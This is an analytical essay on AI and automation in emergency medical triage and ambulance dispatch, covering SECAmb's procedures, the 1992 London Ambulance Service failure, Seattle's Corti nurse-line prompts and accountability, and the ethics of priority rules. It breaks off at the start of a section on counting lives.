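# Values, Autonomy and Accountability in Automated Emergency Triage and Dispatch

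## What happens between an emergency call and the arrival of help?

Emergency medical dispatch means taking calls for urgent medical help and sending someone in response. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Chenais, Lagarde and Gil-Jardiné, 2023) divides it into call answering, in which staff take the call and set its priority, and coordinating, in which they send the best available vehicle. One person may do both jobs in a small centre, while a large centre splits them between a call-taker and a resource dispatcher. The word "dispatcher" covers either role. The caller is often not the patient. Triage means sorting patients by how soon they should receive care. A priority rule is any procedure for deciding who comes first, whether a committee wrote it or a computer derived it from past cases.

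Emergency services need priority rules because at busy times calls arrive faster than crews become available. Software now does some of the prioritizing, which raises questions about autonomy and accountability. In medical ethics, autonomy is a person's ability to make her own decisions and her claim that others respect them. Patients have an interest in autonomy, and so do dispatchers and clinicians who want to judge cases for themselves. The worries that Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) heard from 25 American emergency clinicians in *From 911 to Hospital* included threats to professional autonomy. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision. It includes answerability, the duty to explain and justify the decision to those it affected, and liability, a legal obligation to compensate or to bear a penalty.

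### One call, stage by stage

Suppose a woman in Brighton rings 999, the British emergency number, because her father has chest pain. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) contains the national rules for what happens next. South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), which covers Kent, Surrey and Sussex, sets the local rules, and its *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) describes the dispatcher's work in detail.

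Someone should answer the call within ten seconds on average. The call-taker has to decide almost at once whether the father could die within minutes, and NHS England requires every service to ask a few pre-triage questions before the full interview to identify such cases early. She also needs an address. Ordinary problems can disrupt this stage. CONFIRE, a joint dispatch centre for fire agencies in San Bernardino County, California, lists language barriers, dropped calls and missing locations among the causes of its slowest calls. At SECAmb, some cases sent electronically by other services appear at the wrong point on the map, so dispatchers may not send a vehicle until someone has validated the address. High call volume is also a hazard. SECAmb's *Board Papers 6 August 2026* (2026) record almost 78,000 emergency calls between late June and mid-July, about 16 per cent more than a year before.

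The call-taker then works through a scripted interview. She decides which complaint fits the story and how to record answers that match none of the script's options. The daughter can report only what she sees and knows, and if her account is vague, the call may be given too high or too low a priority. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) gives this problem as a main reason researchers are interested in software.

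At the end of the interview, the call is assigned a priority, which in England is one of four categories. Category 1 covers life-threatening cases and has a standard mean response time of 7 minutes, with nine in ten responses within 15. Category 2 covers emergencies such as a suspected heart attack and has a standard mean of 18 minutes, with nine in ten responses within 40. Category 3 (urgent) and Category 4 (less urgent) have no standard for the mean, but nine in ten responses should be within two hours and three hours respectively. The father is probably in Category 2.

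Category 1 calls and the most pressing Category 2 calls go straight to dispatch. A clinician reviews the other calls before a vehicle is sent, and may telephone the patient for a full assessment. Some patients then receive advice or a referral instead of an ambulance. Similarly, American services often transfer callers whose cases seem less urgent to a telephone nurse line. These reviews carry risk because the clinician cannot see the patient and the service may hold the call back from dispatch during the review. Between April and August 2025, the share of patients managed by telephone alone ranged from 8.5 to 21.7 per cent across English services. Differences in local need and local clinics may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

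If no crew is free, the father joins a queue, which SECAmb calls the stack. Its dispatchers watch the stack continuously and must assign a vehicle to any call that still has no category after 240 seconds. Category determines the order only loosely. For example, if a Category 3 patient has waited 30 minutes and a Category 4 patient has waited two hours, SECAmb tells dispatchers to consider the Category 4 patient first. It makes this exception because many of its Category 4 patients wait longer than the three-hour standard, often twice as long, and a strict ranking would keep them at the bottom of the stack.

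The dispatcher chooses a vehicle based on what the patient needs as well as how far away it is. A cardiac arrest needs at least four people, including a paramedic, and an imminent birth needs two ambulances, one for the mother and one for the baby. The dispatcher may also take a crew off a less serious call and send it to the father. The dispatch software suggests vehicles, but SECAmb tells staff to check the suggestions against the map, the traffic and the crews about to finish at hospital, and warns them "Do not click and forget". Without these checks, two ambulances may pass each other on the way to each other's patients, or three may arrive where one is enough.

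While the father waits, the dispatcher keeps reopening his case to read new notes and look for a nearer crew, makes a written entry every two hours, and passes any clinical concerns to a clinician. His condition can worsen between these checks without anyone in the control room knowing. SECAmb plans software for this stage too. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the plans include live risk signals and prompts when a patient may be deteriorating.

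### The algorithm before the computer

Much of this process was algorithmic long before dispatch services used artificial intelligence. The Medical Priority Dispatch System, used in many countries, is a set of scripted interviews. The dispatcher asks where the patient is, what happened, and whether the patient is awake and breathing, then picks a chief complaint such as chest pain or a fall. Each complaint has its own fixed questions, and the answers lead to a code with a level from Omega and Alpha, the mildest, up to Echo. Each service decides what response a code receives, so two cities can send different vehicles for the same code. SECAmb and many other English services instead use NHS Pathways, which starts by ruling out the conditions that kill fastest and works down toward milder ones. It stops as soon as the answers call for a particular kind of care within a particular time.

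Both systems are designed so that a call-taker without clinical training can follow them. She has some discretion, mainly in choosing the complaint and interpreting what a frightened caller says, but she does not assess the father's heart herself. Chenais and colleagues found in 2023 that most dispatch algorithms in use were still rule-based, with or without a human check.

Anyone can read written rules and object to them. But an error in a national protocol affects every caller whose answers lead to it, whereas a careless dispatcher endangers only the patients on her own shift. HSJ's *All South Central Ambulance Service NHS Foundation Trust articles*, a list of reports by the health management journal, includes one about a review of the national 999 triage system after the death of a young footballer, which may have exposed a recurring flaw in the tool. The rules are also not based on medical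 need alone. When a Category 3 or 4 patient is still aboard a train or an aircraft, SECAmb has its managers consider an upgrade to Category 2, citing the disruption to the transport operator.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a higher one. Any rule that sorts patients on incomplete information has a cut-off, a level of suspicion above which a patient counts as urgent. If a service lowers the cut-off, it catches more of the people who are in danger, but also more who only sound as if they are. Raising it does the reverse. A better question or a more accurate model can reduce both errors, but otherwise the service has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

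When ambulances are plentiful, over-triage wastes little beyond fuel and wages, but when they are scarce, it hurts other patients. Suppose that in one hour 100 people call, 10 of them in real danger, and 20 ambulances are free. A strict rule marks 20 calls as urgent, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Those 8 patients get an ambulance promptly and the other 2 have to wait. A cautious rule marks 40 calls as urgent, including all 10 dangerous ones. This reduces under-triage to zero, but 40 patients now compete for 20 ambulances. If their order within the urgent group is unrelated to danger, only about 5 of the 10 patients in danger get an ambulance promptly.

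Hospitals can ask SECAmb for an emergency transfer when a patient needs, for example, immediate brain surgery elsewhere. Some hospitals made the same request for patients who could wait. SECAmb says this and general pressure on the service contributed to severe delays for patients who needed urgent transfers. It now asks clinicians, when they have time, to identify the critical cases and mark them for priority.

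### Four kinds of newer software

Hou and colleagues reserve the term "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and use "automation" for systems that carry out fixed procedures, but they grant that many products mix the two. In dispatch, it is more useful to ask what the software does than which category it belongs to.

Some programs listen to the call and prompt the dispatcher. Chenais and colleagues describe a system from the Danish company Corti in which one model transcribes the call and another estimates, second by second, whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The system also suggests questions and extracts the address. *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (The Seattle Times, 2026) reports that Seattle's fire department rebuilt its call-taking with custom Corti software. This kind of advice is decision support, which means it takes effect only when the dispatcher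 acts on it.

Other models produce a risk score, which predicts how likely a patient is to suffer a specified bad outcome. They usually work from what the dispatcher has typed, such as age, complaint and free-text notes. Someone must still decide how to respond to each score, and that decision is a priority rule. Of the 18 studies in the review by Lee and colleagues, 11 were about recognising and classifying patients. The review found only two randomised trials, which showed no consistent improvement.

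Other programs choose or move vehicles. They may rank the nearest crews, plan a route through traffic or assign an ambulance outright. In automatic allocation, the software assigns the vehicle unless a person intervenes, and a dispatcher's change to the assignment is called an override. None of this requires machine learning, and finding the nearest free ambulance is a calculation on a map. A study of dispatch AI could therefore leave out automatic allocation, although it goes further toward replacing a human decision than Corti's neural networks do.

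Voice agents ask the caller questions, record the answers and either handle the request or pass the call to a person. One such agent, Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian, answers non-emergency lines in about 15 American states, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*.

### How much happens if nobody steps in

A single test puts these systems in order: what happens to the call if no dispatcher does anything further?

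| Degree of automation | If no dispatcher acts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Silent review after the call | Nothing changes for this patient | Automated clinical audit, planned at SECAmb |
| Prompt during the call | The prompt has no effect | Cora, Snohomish County |
| Recommended priority or vehicle | The patient stays in the queue | SECAmb's vehicle suggestions; probably Magen David Adom |
| Conversation with the caller | The agent completes a routine request, or transfers the call | Ava, Snohomish and Kitsap counties |
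| Automatic allocation | The assignment stands | SECAmb's Auto Dispatch; CONFIRE |

Snohomish County 911, which serves about 900,000 people north of Seattle, uses two Aurelian products, Cora and Ava. Cora helps the dispatcher during live emergency calls by ticking off details already gathered and offering reference material. It never speaks to the caller. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* reported after three months of use that a human still answered every 911 call, and KIRO 7 described Cora as a pilot. Ava has answered the county's non-emergency line since late 2024 and has handled more than 220,000 calls. According to SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), at the end of a routine call Ava sends staff a digital card, with a full transcript, that they can move into the dispatch system.

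Ava answers a non-emergency line, but it also screens calls for emergencies. During a storm in its first 48 hours, the line received roughly 2,500 calls, and Ava flagged 149 of them, about 6 per cent, as possible emergencies and transferred them. One came from a woman whose husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors. Some callers had chosen the wrong line, as frightened people do, so Ava did the first medical triage on a line that was supposed to need none. FOX 13 Seattle does not report how many emergencies Ava missed, and without that number nobody can calculate its under-triage rate.

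Kitsap County, across Puget Sound from Seattle, followed in 2026. Its 278,000 residents previously had only 911 to call. *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (Bainbridge Island Review, 2026) reports that on 18 May the county announced a separate number that Ava answers. In a demonstration described by KIRO 7 (2026), Ava texted a link to a report form to a woman whose purse had been stolen. A caller who thought he was following a drunk driver was transferred to a dispatcher.

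SECAmb has gone furthest among the English cases here. Its dispatchers review and amend the allocations that Auto Dispatch makes for Category 1 calls, whereas under the older arrangement the software suggested and the dispatcher assigned. The service is also applying auto-dispatch to Category 2. HTN's *South East Coast Ambulance Service progress on data platform, cloud, AI, auto-dispatch* reports that it hopes to cut a minute from the time taken to allocate a crew and has so far cut 11 seconds. SECAmb's mean Category 2 response time in 2025/26 was 27 minutes and 46 seconds (Harris, 2026, *Ambulance service in South East improves response times amidst rising demand*), so 11 seconds is less than one per cent of it. Faster allocation doesn't address the lack of a free ambulance or shorten the drive to the father's door, which account for most of his wait.

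CONFIRE reported much larger reductions, but only in one short interval, the time between a call entering the queue and the first crew hearing of it. After CONFIRE automated this step, the interval fell by 92 per cent for Echo calls, 75 per cent for Delta and 19 per cent for Charlie. The centre's reporting leaves out calls that took more than five minutes to process, which are the difficult ones. NHS England has written a requirement for dispatch software to send the nearest available ambulance to every Category 1 and 2 call. SECAmb instructs its dispatchers to send the nearest appropriate ambulance, and much of what they still decide is which ambulance is appropriate.

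Magen David Adom, Israel's national ambulance service, is harder to place on the scale. Waitzman and Abramowitz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel*, describe AI-assisted triage and dispatch as already in use there, with models built from records of past calls. They class such systems as decision support and say clinicians may follow or override the recommendations, which suggests the middle of the scale. But the commentary, submitted in December 2024, contains no accuracy figures or account of what a dispatcher in Israel must do before an ambulance moves.

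## Who decides when software advises the dispatcher?

When asked who is in charge of an AI-assisted control room, services usually answer that a dispatcher can reject whatever the software suggests. The dispatcher can therefore stop a decision about a particular caller, but other people may have shaped that decision months or years earlier, when they chose the data for a model, set the alert threshold or signed a contract with an ambulance company. In London in 1992, managers tried to hand most ambulance allocation to a computer, and the attempt collapsed within two days. In Seattle, dispatchers have kept the final say over every call, but since late 2023 software has prompted them to send some callers to a nurse line.

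### Choices made before the call

A simple decision-support program might analyse an emergency call and display a message when the caller seems better suited to a nurse line than to an ambulance. Its designers first have to decide what it learns from and what it predicts. If they train it on past calls and the dispatchers' decisions, it will imitate those dispatchers, including their bad habits. It will imitate senior clinicians instead if they review the calls and mark the right answer for each. The designers could also use hospital records to have it predict admission, but that differs from predicting who needs an ambulance, because some patients need one urgently and go home the same evening. All three programs could display the same message, and the dispatcher couldn't tell from it which one she had.

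Someone must also set the threshold for the alert. Suppose the program estimates a probability *p* that the caller can safely go to the nurse line, and managers think that diverting a patient who needs an ambulance is *k* times as bad as sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't. Diversion then has the lower expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1), so the alert should appear only above 95 per cent if *k* is 19, or above 80 per cent if *k* is 4. An engineer who picks 80 per cent because it produces a manageable number of alerts has accepted a *k* of 4, perhaps without anyone having discussed it.

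The service's contracts determine how a transfer affects the patient. They can specify how soon an ambulance must come if the nurse asks for one, and whether anybody records the wait. The default also matters, because a busy dispatcher may do nothing. The caller then stays in line for an ambulance if a transfer needs the dispatcher's click, but goes to a nurse if transfers happen automatically unless she cancels them. The same model could therefore divert very different numbers of people depending on the default.

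Making such choices in advance is acceptable, and a medical director with a month to think may well choose better than a dispatcher with less than a minute. But the director makes one choice for all callers without hearing any of them.

### Discretion and the system designer

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a similar shift. They began with political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a police officer or welfare worker who makes policy in practice because general rules leave individual cases for her to settle. Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers had changed this work in large agencies in two steps. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles each case, but she enters the facts into a program that largely determines the result. In a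 system-level bureaucracy, no official handles individual cases. Their main examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner from the number plate, and the fine arrives by post.

This change moves discretion from officials to the people who design the software. Statutes contain vague terms and gaps, which designers have to resolve when they turn a statute into a program. They therefore settle, once and for everybody, questions that officials used to settle case by case. Bovens and Zouridis thought this raised a constitutional problem, because unelected people were doing something close to legislating. They proposed, among other remedies, giving the public access to the programs' decision rules.

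Much of this applies to dispatch. A call-taker working through NHS Pathways is a screen-level official in their sense. SECAmb's automatic allocation for Category 1 calls comes close to the system level, although dispatchers still review what the software has done.

The fit is worse where facts enter the system. A speed camera supplies a number, but a call-taker has to question a frightened daughter and decide whether "he's gone a funny colour" answers the question on her screen. Her interpretation affects everything the program does afterwards. She therefore keeps some of the old discretion, even under a strict script, as long as callers describe symptoms in their own words.

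Machine learning creates another difficulty for the theory. The Dutch designers were translating a statute, so a court could compare the program with the law. A service's rules for its nurse line come mostly from its medical protocols and contracts. When a model learns from examples, nobody writes the rule it applies. The public could learn a good deal about NHS Pathways from a published decision tree. For a neural network, it would be more useful to publish what the model predicts, which calls it learned from, what threshold it uses and how often it is wrong.

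Bovens and Zouridis also studied decisions, such as student grants, that were largely independent of one another. Dispatch decisions affect each other because an ambulance sent to one patient is unavailable to the next, so managers with response-time targets have a strong interest in how the software sorts callers. Discretion in dispatch therefore moves to managers and contractors at least as much as to programmers.

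### London, October 1992

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and took between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. It still worked on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague looked for duplicate reports and passed each form to the allocator for one of three divisions of the city. The allocator chose a vehicle, and another member of staff contacted the crew by telephone or radio. The process was slow and relied on staff to remember earlier calls and keep track of the vehicles.

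Don Page, Paul Williams and Dennis Boyd investigated what came next on behalf of the regional health authority in the *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993). Managers had ordered a system that would take the call details, locate the incident, track every vehicle electronically and send the best-placed one. A human allocator would step in only for the most complex cases. The managers also wanted to end working practices they thought outdated, such as crews or ambulance stations deciding for themselves which vehicle should go. They expected a computer to choose impartially. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, they wanted to go from the street level to the system level in one step, partly because they distrusted their staff's discretion.

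The London dispatch system went into full use on 26 October 1992. To allocate vehicles well, it needed almost perfect information about where each one was and whether it was free. It got that information from tracking equipment and from buttons that crews pressed at each stage of a job. Some crews pressed the wrong button or none, and radio blackspots blocked some of the messages. As a result, the computer had the wrong location or status for some vehicles, and it sometimes sent two vehicles to one incident or failed to send the nearest one.

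Each mismatch generated an exception message for staff to resolve, and the messages arrived faster than anyone could deal with them. Older ones scrolled off the top of the screen. Patients who had waited too long rang again, which added calls to the queue and more messages to the list. Crews who could not understand their instructions radioed the control room, and the extra traffic made it harder for other crews to report where they were. This made the information worse, which in turn made the next allocations worse.

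Under the paper system, an experienced allocator might have noticed a problem and fixed it, but the new arrangement had removed most of her means of doing so. Managers had rearranged the room for the launch, which put staff in unfamiliar positions and separated them from the colleagues they had solved problems with. Managers had also withdrawn the paper forms, so no record outside the computer showed which incidents still needed a vehicle. Staff were present throughout and nominally able to intervene, but they could not see enough of what was happening to know where to start.

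On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to having people choose the vehicles, while the computer still recorded and printed the calls. That worked tolerably until the early hours of 4 November, when the system slowed and then froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time a vehicle was sent and never released it. The backup did not take over, and staff finished the night on paper. Newspapers attributed 20 or 30 deaths to the failures, but the inquiry did not confirm that figure.

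The October failure is more instructive than the November crash, which was an ordinary software fault. Page and his colleagues concluded that on 26 and 27 October "the system did what it had been designed to do". The design was at fault, because nobody had thought through how inaccurate or missing data would affect the system. They found the software incomplete and inadequately tested, and the training patchy. They attributed these faults to an impossible timetable and a purchase that put too much weight on price and gave the work to a small software company with no experience of a comparable system. Managers had pressed on despite warnings from outside the service. The inquiry also described mistrust between managers and staff, who felt little ownership of the system.

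People who took no calls had therefore made most of the decisions that Page and his colleagues criticised, long before the two days of chaos. The inquiry still recommended that the service try computer-aided dispatch again, more slowly and with its staff involved. The London case supports Bovens and Zouridis's claim about where discretion goes, but shows a limit on the system-level model. Unlike a program that decides fines, a control room cannot wait for a clean record of the facts. It has to act on partial and wrong information, and in London it had relied on the judgement of the staff whom the new system was meant to bypass.

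### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

Seattle moved much more gradually. Its fire department, which runs medical dispatch, first let Corti analyse its calls to test whether software could detect cardiac arrest. In 2019 the two signed a data-sharing agreement, which describes a program that analyses voices and intonation and "trains itself by listening to actual calls to identify important factors". The wording does not specify what the factors would be important for. According to The Seattle Times, Corti says it does not own the Seattle data and may not use it to train models for other customers.

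At first the department used the software only to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. It could check far more calls than human reviewers, who could get through only a small percentage. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has provided "real-time, data-driven support" in cities like Seattle since 2019, but the department's assistant chief, Chris Lombard, says live use began in December 2023. Since then Corti's model has analysed every 911 medical call. When a call seems suitable for the nurse line, the dispatcher sees an on-screen message that she can ignore without penalty.

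The nurse line opened in 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), which provides most of the city's basic ambulance transport, runs it from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the patient to a clinic in an Uber or order an ambulance. Before the line opened, AMR's ambulances generally had to meet the city's time standards or face penalties. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department changed the contract in 2022 so that neither the standards nor the city's tracking applied to ambulances ordered by a nurse. That year Pamela Hogan, aged 71, waited more than ten hours for a nurse-ordered ambulance. The live prompts did not exist then, but callers they help to divert today enter the same arrangement.

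This makes the contract at least as important as the model. When a dispatcher accepts a prompt, she moves the caller from a service with a deadline to one without. She can't set a deadline for the nurse's ambulance or find out from the city's records how long earlier callers waited. A wrong prompt would do less damage if the city followed up every transferred call, as some other cities with nurse lines do. The people who negotiated with AMR decided not to follow up, more than a year before the first live prompt.

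Lombard says the prompts were meant to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. In May 2026, while The Seattle Times was asking questions, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32 per cent. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that he had hoped dispatchers would become more consistent in how often they used the line, but that this had not happened. He nevertheless said the work had "validated that this AI system can work".

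The prompts could increase the total number of diverted calls without making dispatchers more consistent. Suppose that before the prompts, one dispatcher diverted 10 of every 100 medical calls to the nurse line and another diverted 30. If each then diverts 32 per cent more, the figures become about 13 and 40. The nurse line gets about a third more callers, and the gap between the dispatchers grows from 20 calls to 26. To narrow the gap, the first dispatcher would have to respond to the prompts much more readily than the second, but a dispatcher who rarely used the line before may be the least inclined to accept advice to use it.

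The prompts therefore seem to have missed the aim that Lombard gives for them, while diversions rose. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, has explained the nurse line as a response to having too few vehicles for a growing number of calls. More diversions serve that purpose, even if dispatchers produce them unevenly, but it would be too cynical to infer that volume was the real purpose all along. The department could not tell The Seattle Times how it measures the technology's success or give a detailed account of its payments to Corti, which come to about $260,000 a year. It also had no public figures on whether callers fared better or worse.

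### Who reviewed the system

Callers did not know that software was analysing their calls, and the public had no chance to comment before the analysis started. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires the city to review technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the department did not put Corti's prompts through that review.

The city had reviewed an older and simpler system, the computer-aided dispatch software that recommends which vehicles to send. That software went through a public consultation, and the city council approved it in March 2021. Garcia and Jones (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, their report for the City Auditor, counted 22 concerns or issues from the consultation and found that the department had addressed 18 of them. But for more than two years the city did not review software that recommends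 holding the ambulance back.

City officials had already questioned whether the ordinance should cover most dispatch data. It exempts information that people knowingly and voluntarily give, for example to obtain a city service, and 911 callers give their names and addresses for that purpose. Garcia and Jones noted that the exemption would not cover what a caller says about somebody else, which is a large gap in emergency medicine because the caller is often not the patient. They recommended that the fire department and the city's technology department consult the city's lawyers and then decide whether any of the data is exempt. The argument for an exemption looks weaker still for Corti, since Scoggins says its messages depend on the caller's pace and tone as well as her words. A woman reporting her father's chest pain means to give his symptoms, but it is hard to say that she knowingly offers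 her tone of voice for analysis.

A review would not have guaranteed much. When the council approved the older software, it asked for an equity analysis of whether the system served different groups of residents equally well. Eighteen months later, Garcia and Jones found that the department had not begun it.

Even before that, in 2019, a city technology officer had warned the fire department about equity in its experiment with AI, as The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* revealed in November 2026. She knew of research in which such systems reproduced racial and gender biases, and she worried about the effect on life-or-death decisions. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere". According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), her memo also mentioned accents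 and disabilities. She gave the warning in the same year as the data-sharing agreement, when it would have been easy to change the training calls or the tests. By 2026, the software had been in live use for more than two years.

The city's general policy on AI came later, in September 2025. It requires a human to review everything an AI system produces for accuracy and bias, as KNKX's *Seattle Mayor Harrell announces new AI plan for city services* (2025) explains. A dispatcher can judge whether the nurse line suits the man she is talking to, but she can't detect bias from his call alone. That requires comparing many callers, for instance to see whether people with strong accents get the message more often than others with the same symptoms, and only the department or Corti has the records to do it. The Urbanist, a Seattle news site, reports that the policy also requires staff to carry out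 a racial equity assessment before they use AI in a new way, though Seattle's live prompts were already nearly two years old when the policy came out.

At a hearing of the council's public safety committee on 8 September 2026, after the newspaper's reports, Scoggins said that transferred calls "are now out of our system" and that tracking them was up to AMR. The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, replied that the average caller might not see the distinction, since AMR works for the city. He wants the city to track these waits and consider time standards for them. That would mean reopening a five-year contract signed in 2025. Dispatchers therefore cannot change what happens after a transfer, and for now the council cannot do so without AMR's agreement.

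The hearing led to no immediate change in the prompts. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that another councillor, Rob Saka, approved of the department's approach and told the committee that people must stay in the loop "end to end in the journey". However, diverted callers are passed to Texas, and the city no longer follows what happens to them.

The department has promised to be open about its use of AI from now on. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a pilot called Corti Assistant. This may well be a different product, because Lombard said in June that AI note-taking for firefighters was going through the city's full process. In November, experts called on the city to suspend the live prompts until a public evaluation is complete. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly with AI and so a weak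 source, reports that the mayor's office has promised a public update on the city's AI in early 2027.

### What the dispatcher's final say proves

The department and Corti both answer their critics by saying that the dispatcher decides. A Corti spokesperson wrote that a trained dispatcher makes every determination by following the department's protocols, and that the software's role is to support this work, "not replace or override clinical judgment". Scoggins told the council that the choice to use the nurse line "still rests with the dispatcher".

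There is good evidence for this. Dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and nothing happens to the caller if they do. The disappointing result on consistency also supports the department's case. If dispatchers were just obeying the software, their diversion rates should have moved closer together, because the same model advised them all. The rates stayed apart, which suggests that dispatchers were still using their own judgement.

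But the total rose by 32 per cent, so for every 100 callers who went to the nurse line before, 132 went afterwards. If the prompts caused the increase, about 32 of those 132 would have stayed on the ambulance side without them. A dispatcher approved each of those 32 transfers and could truthfully say that the decision was hers, but the callers also went to a nurse because the department had switched on the software in December 2023. The defence that a dispatcher authorised each transfer does not explain why there are now more of them.

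The increase in diversions might have other causes. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of a rise in calls, and Scoggins says calls are rising rapidly. If medical calls had grown by a third, diversions could have grown by a third without anyone changing their behaviour. The Seattle Times gives only the percentage, not the number of calls behind it. The main reason for believing in the effect is that Sayre, who wanted the project to succeed, credited the technology with it. If the prompts did raise diversions, they influence who gets an ambulance quickly; otherwise, it is unclear what the city is getting for its money.

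The increase also doesn't show that anyone came to harm. Corti may be right about the protocols, and dispatchers may previously have been sending ambulances to many people whom the protocols would have referred to a nurse. The prompts would then enforce an existing rule. But enforcing it more strictly is itself a decision about patients, and the department's managers are responsible for it because they chose to remind dispatchers of this rule rather than another.

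The prompts, as the department describes them, also work in only one direction. A message appears when the model detects a call that should go to the nurse line, but nobody has described one that appears when a dispatcher is about to transfer someone who needs an ambulance. Such prompts can correct a dispatcher who diverts too few callers but not one who diverts too many, so even accurate messages could only increase diversions. Dispatchers may also come to trust the messages too readily, a form of automation bias, but diversions would rise even if they weighed every message with care.

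A fairly simple trial could settle much of this. The department could switch the prompts off during randomly chosen shifts and compare how many callers dispatchers diverted with and without them. It would also need to find out how many of the diverted callers called 911 again, how many ended up in hospital, and how long they waited for any ambulance that a nurse ordered. The comparison requires only the department's own records. The follow-up is harder because the city stopped tracking those ambulances in 2022. Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington is evaluating the program, but they did not immediately give details.

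In the meantime, the department may extend the system. Sayre said in 2025 that the next step was to turn it on for "higher-acuity" calls, meaning those from sicker patients. The risk would depend on how the software was used. Warning dispatchers of a possible heart attack would mostly risk over-triage, while suggesting the nurse line would risk under-triage of patients for whom a long wait is much more dangerous.

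## Which values can a priority rule contain?

Setting the threshold for a nurse-line prompt requires deciding how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Ordering a queue for ambulances requires similar decisions about every caller, and medical facts cannot settle them. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." A doctor can estimate that one patient has a 30 per cent chance of dying and another a 6 per cent chance, but whether the first should therefore go ahead of the second is an ethical question.

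The three bioethicists, from the US National Institutes of Health, were writing about organs, vaccines and intensive care beds. They called a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it gives weight to something that doesn't. An insufficient principle can still form part of a good rule, but a flawed one cannot. Ambulances differ from livers because most callers who lose out get an ambulance later. A dispatcher is therefore mainly rationing time, which affects several of these verdicts.

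### Urgency and the benefit of speed

Most emergency services start from urgency and try to reach the sickest patient first. The patient in the greatest danger has the most to lose, while a healthier one may recover unaided or get help later. Persad and colleagues connect this principle with the "rule of rescue", the conviction that we must try to save people facing imminent death. The principle also relies on estimating what will happen to a patient without treatment, which clinicians do every day.

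They still reject treating the sickest first, because it ignores how much the treatment would achieve. It also gives a liver to someone acutely ill today over someone with a slower disease who may be worse off next year. They allow that the principle makes sense when scarcity is temporary, because doctors can then save the sickest patient now and the other one later, though even then the second patient is not guaranteed another chance.

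On a quiet night, a shortage of ambulances is temporary in this sense, since another crew will be free in 20 minutes. The shortage at SECAmb is less clearly temporary, given its long Category 4 waits. A patient near the bottom of the stack may get an ambulance only after becoming sicker.

The defence from temporary scarcity also assumes that the sickest patient cannot wait and the other one can. This is true of a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle. But the danger a patient is in differs from the harm that delay would do her, so a rule based on danger can misjudge the harm from delay.

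Suppose one ambulance is free now and another will be free in 20 minutes. Patient A has a 6 per cent risk of death if a crew reaches him now and 10 per cent if it reaches him later. Patient B's risk is 30 per cent now and 31 per cent later. Sending the first ambulance to B gives 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 expected deaths, while sending it to A gives 0.06 + 0.31 = 0.37. Over 100 such pairs, ranking by risk would result in about three more deaths than sending the first ambulance to the patient whose risk it reduces most.

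Let *e* be a patient's risk if reached early and *l* the risk if reached late. Serving A first is better when *e*(A) + *l*(B) is less than *e*(B) + *l*(A), or equivalently when *l* − *e* is larger for A than for B. Only this difference matters, and it is 4 percentage points for A and 1 for B.

| Rule | Who goes first | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of death | B | 0.40 |
| Greatest benefit from speed | A | 0.37 |
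| First come, first served | Whoever rang first | 0.37 or 0.40 |
| Coin toss | A or B, with equal chances | 0.385 |

B's family might object that B has much worse prospects and so deserves more concern. Philosophers call the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off prioritarianism. The extra weight can vary. If a point of reduced risk counts twice as much for B as for A, A still goes first, and B goes first only if it counts more than four times as much. Strict priority to the sickest is far more extreme, because it would send the first ambulance to B even if speed made no difference to him.

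Ranking by benefit is hard because a service's records show what happened to each patient but not what would have happened after a different wait. Suppose dispatchers have always sent crews quickly to patients like B and let patients like A wait. The records would show death rates of 30 per cent for B and 10 per cent for A, but not that a faster response lowers the rate by 1 percentage point for B and 4 for A. To estimate those effects, researchers need similar patients whom crews reached at different speeds for reasons unrelated to their condition, for example because an ambulance happened to be passing. Developers may well settle for predicting risk simply because the records contain the data to do so.

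Benefit can also include preventing disability and pain. A stroke patient who waits may survive but lose her speech. A man with a broken hip may face much the same risk of death whether he waits one hour or three, but the longer wait leaves him in pain for two more hours. A service that counts only deaths would give those two hours almost no weight.

### Should the number of lives count?

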